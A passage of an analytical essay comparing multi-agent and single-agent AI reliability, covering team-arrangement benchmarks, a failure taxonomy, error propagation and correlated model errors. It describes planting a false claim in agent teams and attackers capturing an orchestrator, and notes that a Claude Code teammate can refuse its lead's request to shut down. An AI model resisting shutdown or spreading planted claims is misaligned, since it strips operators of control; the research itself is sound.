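Official recognition of the concern is recent and partial. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, describe the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions among agents, and report that AI safety institutes have started developing ways to evaluate such interactions. Both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has campaigned on the issue, so they may overstate the code's significance. A year later, Social Europe still criticised the EU's AI Act for focusing on individual models. It compared this to financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, which examined individual banks but overlooked the system they formed.

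### One long-running agent also compounds errors

The main counterargument is that a single agent has many of the same problems. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes ten steps without error 90.4% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a hundred steps only 36.6% of the time. Long runs may be worse than this because, as Cal Newport explains in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the program that runs an agent keeps feeding the model an account of what has happened so far, and that account becomes cluttered over time.

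Hammond and colleagues' own experiment supports the reply. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well the model could answer ten factual questions from the new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They present this as a risk of AI networks, but one model did all the rewriting. The facts were lost because there were many steps, and a lone agent on a long task might lose them in the same way.

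Understanding AI suggests that dividing work among agents may help them get around the limits of one model's context window, though it also warns of groupthink. Whether this helps overall depends on what the agents lose when they hand work over. Suppose five agents do the ten steps in turn, and each of the four handovers succeeds 98% of the time. If the steps are no more reliable than before, the team finishes without error 83.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a single agent. To match the single agent, the team would have to cut the error rate at each step from 1% to about 0.2%.

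So compounding errors are not unique to composite systems. That reply is weaker against the arguments about interactions, because testing a lone agent tests the whole system, while testing components separately leaves their combinations untested. But a developer can also test the whole team, and most of what Hammond and colleagues describe is more a reason to do that than to avoid building teams. They say they almost entirely neglect the possible benefits, such as greater robustness, so their list of risks cannot show that a composite system is worse on balance.

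Testing the whole team costs more, though, and the results go out of date sooner. If a team uses five different models and each supplier releases four updates a year, its owner may have to repeat the full test twenty times a year, compared with four times for a single model.

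## The case that the arrangement decides: containing and repairing errors

Both cases so far can be right, because they mostly describe different systems. The voters in Condorcet's theorem never see each other's answers, while the agents that worry Hammond and colleagues respond to one another constantly. People who hold the third position expect every component to make mistakes, and they call a system robust if it stops mistakes before they reach the output. Whether it does depends on which components read each other's work, which ones check it, and whether the task divides into parts. A designer chooses most of this, so on this view a fragile system usually has a repairable design fault.

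If that is right, the same models should succeed in one arrangement and fail in another, and a designer should be able to repair a system without replacing its models.

### The same models in five arrangements

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, both alone and in four kinds of team. The teams were an ensemble, a multi-agent debate, an orchestrated team, and a hybrid in which workers report to an orchestrator but can also message each other. Each team had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the design called for one. Prompts and tools stayed the same throughout.

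The six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, all require an agent to use tools over several steps. The study tested nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks (180 configurations) and eight models in the same arrangements on the other two (80), for a total of 260. The figures here are from the April 2026 version of the study and differ from those in earlier versions.

The table shows the single agents' average success rate on each benchmark and how much it changed when the models worked in the best and worst kinds of team.

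| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | orchestrated, +80.8% | ensemble, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 31.8% | debate, +9.2% | ensemble, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | debate, +5.6% | ensemble, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | ensemble, +1.7% | orchestrated, −19.2% |
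| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | ensemble, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | ensemble, −70.0% |

The changes are relative. On Finance Agent, +80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, and on PlanCraft, −70.0% means it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change over all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, which hides these large gains and losses.

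The traces suggest why the two extremes differ. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could see the inventory and looking up the recipe takes one step. Financial research is easier to divide. A single agent searched for merger news, then company filings, and ran out of steps before it had searched widely enough. In the team, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered filings and a third covered the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

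When the total token budget is fixed, dividing a task among agents leaves fewer tokens for each turn. Kim and colleagues matched the systems at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns, or about 670 tokens per turn, while orchestrated teams averaged 27.7 turns, or about 170 tokens per turn. The number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so the researchers expect ten agents to need about 157 turns, and a fixed budget to leave too few tokens per turn beyond three or four agents. This limit is not firm, since one of the weaker models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best in teams of seven.

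The matching did not cover all of the systems' token use. Orchestrated teams solved nearly the same share of tasks as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had only 21.5 successes per thousand tokens, against 67.7, so they must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Part of the gain on Finance Agent may therefore come from extra computation. The losses on PlanCraft are harder to explain this way, because extra tokens should have helped the teams.

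### When one agent is good enough

Kim and colleagues report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves few failures for a team to correct, while the overhead of coordination remains.

The 45% comes from an equation fitted to all 260 results. Other things being equal, adding agents changes the predicted success rate in proportion to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. This expression is zero at *P* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the equation predicts that adding agents lowers the success rate.

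The rule fits 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. When a single agent scored below 45%, at least one of the four teams beat it. When it scored 45% or more, no team did, with one exception: GPT-5 rose from 65% to 70% in a debate. But each score rests on only 20 tasks, and chance alone would produce part of this pattern, because a single agent is easier to beat after an unlucky run than after a lucky one, especially for the best of four teams. Workbench doesn't fit the rule well, since debate still brought a small gain over single agents that averaged 62.9%.

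The statistics behind the threshold are also weaker than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. The −0.236 estimate, the basis for the claim that teams help less as single agents improve, is no longer statistically significant after either accounting for similarities among results from the same benchmark (*p* = 0.105) or correcting for the number of hypotheses tested (*p* = 0.084).

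Kim and colleagues nevertheless call this saturation effect their most robust finding. The term that survives both corrections is instead the single agent's success rate by itself, and its coefficient is positive. That shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too. The 45% threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb, but before relying on it, a designer should compare a team with a single agent on the actual task.

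### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues report that ensembles amplified errors 17.2 times, debates 7.8 times, hybrids 5.1 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. They attribute the difference to checking. An orchestrator can compare the workers' reports before merging them, whereas nothing in their ensemble compares the answers.

Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, the orchestrated teams on 53.7%, and the ensembles on 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. The 17-fold figure therefore can't be a ratio of wrong answers, since even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often as a single agent. At the task level, Kim and colleagues put amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3.

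The larger numbers are estimates, based on the tokens in each trace, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many tasks fail. Suppose an agent misreads one figure in a company's accounts, and ten later messages build on the mistake. The trace then contains ten messages of wasted work, but the team has failed only one task, which it might have failed anyway.

The 17.2 should be treated with caution even as a measure of wasted work. The members of the ensemble never exchange messages, so it is hard to see how they could have coordination failures, and a separate count in the same study found none. The researchers also used one amplification figure per arrangement for all six benchmarks, and found that it did not predict success after accounting for other features of the teams (*p* = 0.658). The figure is not evidence against voting either, because this ensemble did not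 vote.

The kinds of error in the traces are better evidence for central checking. Single agents failed to use something already established at rates between 15.8% and 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for orchestrated teams. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over who does what, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in orchestrated teams and 12.4% in hybrids. This fits the third position quite well, because hybrids have the same central checker but add connections by letting workers message each other.

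### Choosing an arrangement in advance

If the arrangement decides the outcome, a designer would want to know the best one before building anything. The full equation from Kim and colleagues explains a little over a third of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated *R*² = 0.373). Yet it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of such configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a method that used only model capability.

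These results are compatible because choosing the better system only requires ranking the systems correctly. If the equation predicts 60% for an orchestrated team and 50% for a single agent, and they actually score 40% and 30%, both predictions are 20 points too high, but choosing the system with the higher prediction is still correct.

The equation is less useful for predicting how often an arrangement will succeed. Model capability, the number of tools and the number of agents alone give an *R*² of 0.360. Sixteen further terms, most of them about coordination, raise it by only 0.013. On a standard score that penalises extra terms, the full equation does slightly worse than the simpler one. Coordination may decide which arrangement performs best, but it adds little to a forecast of that arrangement's success rate.

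The 87% also applies only to familiar benchmarks and models, since the held-out configurations used the same ones as the rest. Kim and colleagues then tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. The equation predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, at 56.0%. The hybrids scored between 39% and 44%, and an orchestrated team or a debate did better each time, at 48% to 50%. The prediction of the best arrangement was therefore wrong for every new model, which is where a designer would most want to rely on it.

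### What goes wrong inside a team

Success rates do not show what happened in failed runs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems and developed a taxonomy of failures called MAST. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

Six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They had no list of expected failures and recorded what they saw until new traces showed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled small batches separately, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. By then they had worked out the definitions together, so the 0.79 they reached on two systems not used to develop them is probably a fairer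 figure.

OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the full collection. In a comparison with the experts, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were also marked by the experts. The labels identify the kind of failure, which is easier to determine than which agent caused it.

The table lists the 14 kinds of failure and their shares of all those recorded.

| Group | Kinds of failure | Share |
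|---|---|---|
| System design | repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying an assigned role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 32.4% |
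| Verification | checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

A user asked ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, for a word-guessing game without a fixed list of words, but it produced one with a fixed list. In another system, an agent that operated a phone service had the required username format but did not send it to its supervisor. The supervisor did not request it, and the logins kept failing. ChatDev also wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

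The shares reflect this collection more than composite systems in general, because three of the seven systems supplied 83% of the traces, and 200 traces used CodeLlama, a small model that failed very often.

### Design or model?

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how people organise the agents rather than from the limits of each agent. They cite Perrow for the point that even an organisation of capable people can fail disastrously if its structure is bad, and conjecture that better models alone will not remove the problem.

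Some direct evidence comes from a comparison of ChatDev with MetaGPT, another simulated software company, on the same programming tasks and with the same model, GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. The researchers suggest that MetaGPT's written procedures keep its agents on task, while ChatDev's separate testing and review phases catch more mistakes.

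But changing the model also made a large difference. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In ChatDev, agents disobeyed their roles in 45 of 100 runs with CodeLlama, but in only four with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder. MAST classifies this failure as a system design problem, yet a better model mostly avoided it with the same system design. A failure's category in MAST is therefore not evidence of its cause.

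All the traces also come from multi-agent systems, so they cannot show how often a single agent would repeat steps or fail to detect that it had finished. Cemri and colleagues looked especially for failures that better design might prevent, so their taxonomy cannot be used to determine how many failures design causes. A better test is to change the design, keep the same model, and compare the number of failures.

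### What redesign repaired

Cemri and colleagues did this with two systems. In ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer had been ending discussions with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers first rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, and told the reviewer agents to look for unusual cases. Separately, they replaced the one-way sequence of phases with a loop that ends only when the chief technology officer agent confirms that the program satisfies every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

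The other system, built with the AG2 toolkit, solves mathematics problems. The prompt repair added a section on verification. The new arrangement divided the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the discussion.

| System and test | Before | Better prompts | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, school mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
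| AG2 with GPT-4o, school mathematics | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, writing whole programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short functions) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, comes from a test with 32 tasks. ChatDev completed 8 before the repairs, 11 with better prompts and 13 with the loop, so 19 still failed. A loop makes more calls to the model, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Cemri and colleagues do not consider the improvements substantial, and think reliable systems will need deeper changes, including stronger verification and better communication between agents.

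Whether the repairs worked also depended on the model. AG2's new arrangement helped with GPT-4o, but the gain with GPT-4 was too small to distinguish from chance. If a company repairs a team of agents and then changes the model, the repair may no longer work.

On the other hand, both kinds of repair reduced failures across the taxonomy, according to o1's labels. If fixing one fault usually exposed others, some kinds of failure should have become more common. This is mild evidence that repairs in composite systems don't tend to backfire, though it comes from only two systems on small tests.

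### How one false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single error through six common frameworks for building teams of agents, whereas the repair trials count failures. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. At each step, they counted how many agents repeated the claim or relied on it, leaving out any that mentioned it only to reject it. Planting the same error each time let them study how it spread without waiting for agents to make their own mistakes.

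In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up using the false claim, even in some teams that had a reviewer. How the error spread depended on how the agents were connected. In chains, where each agent passes work to the next, it advanced one agent at a time. In stars, where workers communicate through a central agent, it reached the workers as soon as the central agent accepted it. Where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly all of them within three steps.

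Xie and colleagues describe this with a model much like those for infectious disease. Let *sᵢ*(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the error in round *t*. An agent that holds it drops it with probability *δ*. An agent that doesn't hold it accepts it from each infected agent whose messages it reads, with probability *β* for each. This gives

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*))[1 − ∏(1 − *βsⱼ*(*t*))],

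where the product covers every agent *j* that agent *i* reads. For debates and other groups in which all agents read each other, the best fit was *β* = 0.37. An agent that hears the claim from one infected colleague would then accept it 37% of the time, and one that hears it from three would accept it 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). The model treats three repetitions as three separate chances to be persuaded, even if all three colleagues got the claim from the same place.

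While few agents hold the error, the bracket is roughly *β* times the sum of the *sⱼ*, and each round multiplies the error by about 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*). Here *A* is the table of which agents read which others, and *ρ*(*A*), its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly the connections feed messages back. The error therefore grows if

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

For *n* agents that all read each other, *ρ*(*A*) is *n* − 1, so five agents in a debate have *ρ*(*A*) = 4. For a central agent that exchanges messages with *k* workers, it is √*k*, so a centre with four workers has *ρ*(*A*) = 2. A strictly one-way chain has *ρ*(*A*) = 0 and can never meet the condition, but an error can still pass down it from agent to agent. The condition is a warning sign of early runaway growth, but containment is not guaranteed when it is not met.

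The fitted values suggest that the arrangement matters less than this position implies. The estimates of *δ* were between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error once they had it. With *δ* that low and *β* at least 0.37, any group with a loop in its connections meets the condition. Rearranging the connections changes how fast the error spreads and which agents it reaches first, but containing it requires agents that accept fewer false claims, or something that corrects the ones they do accept.

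These numbers probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because an agent has strong reason to trust its own instructions. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages. The claims rarely reached the final result when stated alone, but usually did when they were made to look authoritative. An error's spread may depend as much on how far agents trust its source as on how many agents it can reach.

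### Does a central checker remove the weakness or move it?

The same experiments directly tested central checking. Xie and colleagues used two star-shaped teams, one in LangGraph and one in CrewAI, and planted the error first in the central agent and then in a worker instead. The central agent passed its own errors to everybody but blocked most errors from workers. An error planted in the central agent infected 100% of the agents in both teams, while one planted in a worker infected only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

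Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on where errors start. Suppose a LangGraph team has a centre and four workers, all equally likely to introduce an error. The average infection is (100 + 4 × 9.7)/5, or about 28%, much less than in a group where everyone reads everyone and an error reaches nearly all the agents wherever it starts. If the centre introduces errors ten times as often as each worker does, the average rises to 74%. An attacker who can choose where to plant an error will choose the centre, where the central check gives no protection. A central checker therefore reduces the damage from scattered accidents but makes the centre's own mistakes, or its capture by an attacker, much more serious.

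Strong models were slightly more useful as workers than as orchestrators in the mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus. With models from each of the three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong workers outscored a strong orchestrator with weak workers, by 21% to 19% in the case of OpenAI's models. These are small differences on one benchmark, and the teams were not under attack, but they suggest that an orchestrator cannot make up for poor work from the models below it.

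The information a checker has access to matters more than its place in the team. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled or still contained notes about unfinished work, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. They recommend testing at several levels and using outside knowledge. In the advice service, the orchestrator would have to open the current statute to detect that the statute agent has quoted a repealed law, because it cannot tell this from its workers' reports alone.

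Xie and colleagues propose a checker that intercepts every message between agents. It breaks each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that the record supports. If a claim contradicts the record, the checker returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence, to be rewritten. For claims the record doesn't settle, the operator can choose to check all of them against outside evidence, only those from influential agents, or none. If the operator chooses none, the checker passes these claims on labeled as uncertain.

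In the model, blocking doubtful claims lowers *β* and early correction raises *δ*. A five-agent debate shows why both are needed. With *β* at 0.37, *βρ*(*A*) is 1.48. Correction alone could not prevent early growth, because *δ* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If *δ* rose to 0.5, *β* would also have to fall below 0.125 to prevent it.

Xie and colleagues report that the checker kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs, without any change to the connections between agents. This is a large improvement on teams in which the error usually prevailed, but up to about one run in nine still fails. The checker also becomes a new centre, so if it wrongly confirms a false claim, it will treat later true claims that contradict the false one as errors and send them back. However, its record shows where each claim entered and how it moved between agents, which an ordinary orchestrator's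 decisions may not show.

### Early correction and stopping

Timing matters as well as position. Xie and colleagues corrected a planted error at different points in a simulated software project. When they corrected it at the second step, the team had produced one round of work containing the error. By the sixth step, it had produced 3.9 rounds. The later correction conflicts with designs, code and tests that agree with one another because they rest on the same mistake. This measure is rather weak evidence, since an error left alone for longer will almost inevitably affect more work. It does not show how often late corrections fail, which would be a better test of correctability.

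Repair is also only part of correctability, because an operator may need to stop a group of agents in the middle of a task. The repair trials by Cemri and colleagues did not test this, because they changed the systems between runs. The checker proposed by Xie and colleagues does not test it either, because the agents keep working after the checker gives up on a claim that has failed several rewrites.

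The arrangement probably affects an operator's ability to stop the agents, but not in the same way that it affects errors. With an orchestrator, the operator can send the order to stop to one agent, but the workers still have to obey it, and a teammate in Claude Code can refuse its lead's request to shut down. In a debate, no agent has the authority to stop the others. An operator who controls the software that runs the agents can cut them all off at once, but must then find out which emails they have sent and which files they have left half-edited.

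## Do the components fail on the same questions?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, and a checker can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Components that communicate can pass errors to each other, but components that never communicate may also fail on the same inputs, a possibility software engineers tested for forty years ago.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

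N-version programming builds an ensemble from ordinary programs. Several people separately write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 and some Swedish railway signals relied on comparing the outputs of two separately written programs.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those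 of a 28th, heavily tested program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. Based on the study's test statistic, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times if failures had been independent. They did so 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities. The specification required comparing angles, but four programmers compared their cosines, which gives wrong results at limited precision. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

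Voting still helped a great deal. On average, one program failed about 700 times in a million, and a majority of three failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the majority would have failed about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's reliability.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programming process had been too casual. They cited their own experiment, in which the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also reported that a NASA-led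 group, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own and had also rejected independence.

A more important objection for AI ensembles is one critic's argument that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors, because otherwise the system can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is needed has failed. This is true of an aircraft in flight, but the advice service could send a split vote to a housing lawyer. For the service, a failure in which all the components give the same wrong answer is therefore more dangerous than one in which their answers differ.

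*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages to write 69 programs, 48 of which passed the screening. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

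The average AI-written program failed 387 times in a million, less often than the average student's program, but voting helped less. A majority vote of three programs still failed 131 times in a million on average, a threefold improvement compared with about seventeenfold in 1986. The averages imply that a shared failure typically made nearly a third of all possible groups of three fail, compared with about 3% in 1986, so far more of the AI-written programs must have failed together. Even so, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues reasonably conclude that the method is useful despite the correlation.

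### Language models choose the same wrong answers

The best-known measurements for language models come from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared arrangements of agents. The paper uses the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, HELM, to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, this happened 60% of the time on average.

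HELM's questions have four options, three of them wrong, so two models that each picked a wrong option at random would agree 33% of the time. The other leaderboard's questions have between three and ten options. For a question with *k* options, the chance of agreement is 1/(*k* − 1), which averages 12.7% over all the questions. The models agreed 42.3% of the time.

This baseline is low because some wrong options are usually more tempting than others. If 70% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option, 20% choose another and 10% choose the third, two such models choosing independently would agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Agreement above the baseline therefore doesn't prove that the models share training data. The cause of the agreement doesn't change the result of a vote, however.

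The 60% also covers only questions that both models missed, so it measures how similar their mistakes are, not how often they miss the same question.

Choosing models from different companies helped only slightly. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after accounting for accuracy. Accuracy had a much larger effect. The fitted equation gives about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation above average. According to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own*, a separate analysis of more than 130 models also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Replacing every component with a better one may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase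 the proportion that the components share.

### How many independent voters is a panel worth?

The effective number of voters expresses correlation as a loss of evidence. Score each component 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the scores of any two components. If *ρ* is 0, one component's score says nothing about the other's, and if it is 1, they are always wrong together. Let each score have variance *σ*². Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the standard result that the average of *n* equally correlated scores has variance

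*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

The average of *m* independent scores has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

effective number of voters = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Three components at *ρ* = 0.5 are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent voters. Ten are equivalent to 1.8, and the total never exceeds 1/*ρ* = 2, however many components are added. Chen measured an average *ρ* of 0.53 among 67 models on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. By this formula, the 67 models are equivalent to about 1.9 independent voters.

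The formula describes how much an average varies, not how often a majority is right. Two panels with the same *ρ* can have very different majority-vote accuracy.

### What pairwise correlation leaves out

Chen's main argument is about the co-failure rate *β*, the share of questions that every component gets wrong. If a system returns one of its components' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *β*, because on those questions it has only wrong answers to choose from. This limit applies whether the system chooses by vote or uses a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. It does not apply to a system that can write a new answer, such as an orchestrated team that combines partial findings.

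Developers usually measure how often pairs of models fail together, but this cannot reveal *β* when there are three or more models. Chen proves it with three models that are each wrong half the time, where each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. A quarter is what independence would give (½ × ½), so every pairwise correlation is zero. At least two different patterns fit these figures:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
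|---|---|---|
| All three right | 25% | 0% |
| Exactly one wrong | 0% | 75% |
| Exactly two wrong | 75% | 0% |
| All three wrong (*β*) | 0% | 25% |
| Highest possible accuracy (1 − *β*) | 100% | 75% |
| Majority vote right | 25% | 75% |

In the first pattern, some model is always right, but it is usually outvoted. In the second, all three models sometimes fail together, but the vote is right on every other question. A low *β* therefore does not by itself make the vote accurate. For three models with fixed pairwise figures, a higher *β* always makes the vote more accurate, because the shared failures are concentrated on fewer questions and two wrong models outvote the third less often. The majority is wrong at a rate of 3*p*₂ − 2*β*, where *p*₂ is the average rate at which a pair is wrong together.

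*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something like the first pattern in real models. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so *β* was 1.6%. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a shared wrong answer could easily outvote the correct ones.

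Some of the 98.4% may also come from lucky guesses. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would all miss a question only 1.3% of the time (0.75¹⁵). On multiple-choice tests, a low *β* can therefore make a large panel seem more capable than it is.

### Counting shared failures in 67 models

Chen collected answers from 67 AI models by 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model had answered 330 of the MATH-500 problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of these, so the share that every model failed (*β*) was 0.052. Chen then fitted a statistical model in which each question has a hidden difficulty that affects all the AI models, matching the average rate at which pairs of them fail together. It predicted a *β* of 0.021, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 0.023.

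The likely explanation is that a few problems are too hard for almost every model. Suppose 5% of problems are too hard for all of them, and each model independently gets about 16% of the rest wrong, for an overall error rate of 20%. Three models would then all fail on 5.4% of problems. Adding more models could remove the 0.4% due to coincidence, but not the 5%. Chen found that the gap between observed and predicted *β* grew with the number of models, as this explanation implies.

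The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. It comes from a single-author preprint, and the estimate of *β* rests on 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.030 to 0.081. The prediction of 0.021 corresponds to about seven problems, so errors in the answer key or grading on ten problems would account for the whole excess. The result also depends on the statistical method. An earlier version of the analysis, which used an unsuitable measure of correlation, found that *β* was 32 times the prediction. Chen now calls that figure spurious and puts *β* at about 2.5 times the prediction.

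The pattern recurred in other tests. Eighteen models all failed on 5 of 63 hard programming problems. On 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, 52 models never all failed on the same question. When Chen removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions, according to a panel of AI judges. Using fewer models makes universal failure more likely, but having no options to guess from probably matters too. A tenant who asks the advice service about her deposit doesn't supply answer options, so multiple-choice results probably understate *β* for the service.

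The main obstacle on these tests was knowing which model to believe, not the ceiling. The best single model solved 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems, and a perfect router would have solved 94.8%. Chen tried four routers on an easier mix of questions with 15 models. The best captured about 9% of the possible gain, which was not distinguishable from zero, and a router that was itself a language model sent every question to the same one of the 15.

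### When different models helped

A vote among different models was often less accurate than the best model in the panel. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On MMLU-Pro, the vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the panel's best model, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

Diversity helped when the models were about equally good. Chen compared panels of three different models, drawn from six that scored between 74% and 86.5%, with three answers from the best single model. Repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, so three of them were equivalent to 1.15 independent voters. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.42, so three were equivalent to 1.63. The mixed panels scored higher in all 60 splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2.0 points and not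 statistically significant. Liu's gain on 30 competition problems was much larger.

Choosing the members carefully also helps a little. In their ICML paper *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, they add one model at a time, choosing whichever model's answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. On medical questions converted to true-or-false form, this method first selected two OpenAI models, then a weaker model from another company, Qwen3-235B, over other accurate OpenAI models.

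With five models, the method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The most accurate model alone was wrong about 17% of the time, so the method's five models improved on it by less than one percentage point. A rule that more aggressively avoided similar answers picked several weak models, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. The method needs questions with known answers to choose the models and to learn how to combine them.

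Turkmen and colleagues also derive a limit for very large panels. Let every model have accuracy *α*, and let *ρ* now be the correlation between hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. Even the best way of combining the answers leaves an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*)/√*ρ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With 80% accuracy and *ρ* = 0.5, this floor is 11.7%, however many models take part. Nine independent models with the same accuracy would have an error rate of 2%.

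The statistical model behind this formula closely matched the shared errors of the 12 models in the medical test, but Chen found that the same kind of model underestimated *β*. Both findings could be right, because Chen's underestimate was small for small groups and did not appear on multiple-choice science questions, and the medical questions were true-or-false.

### What agreement is worth

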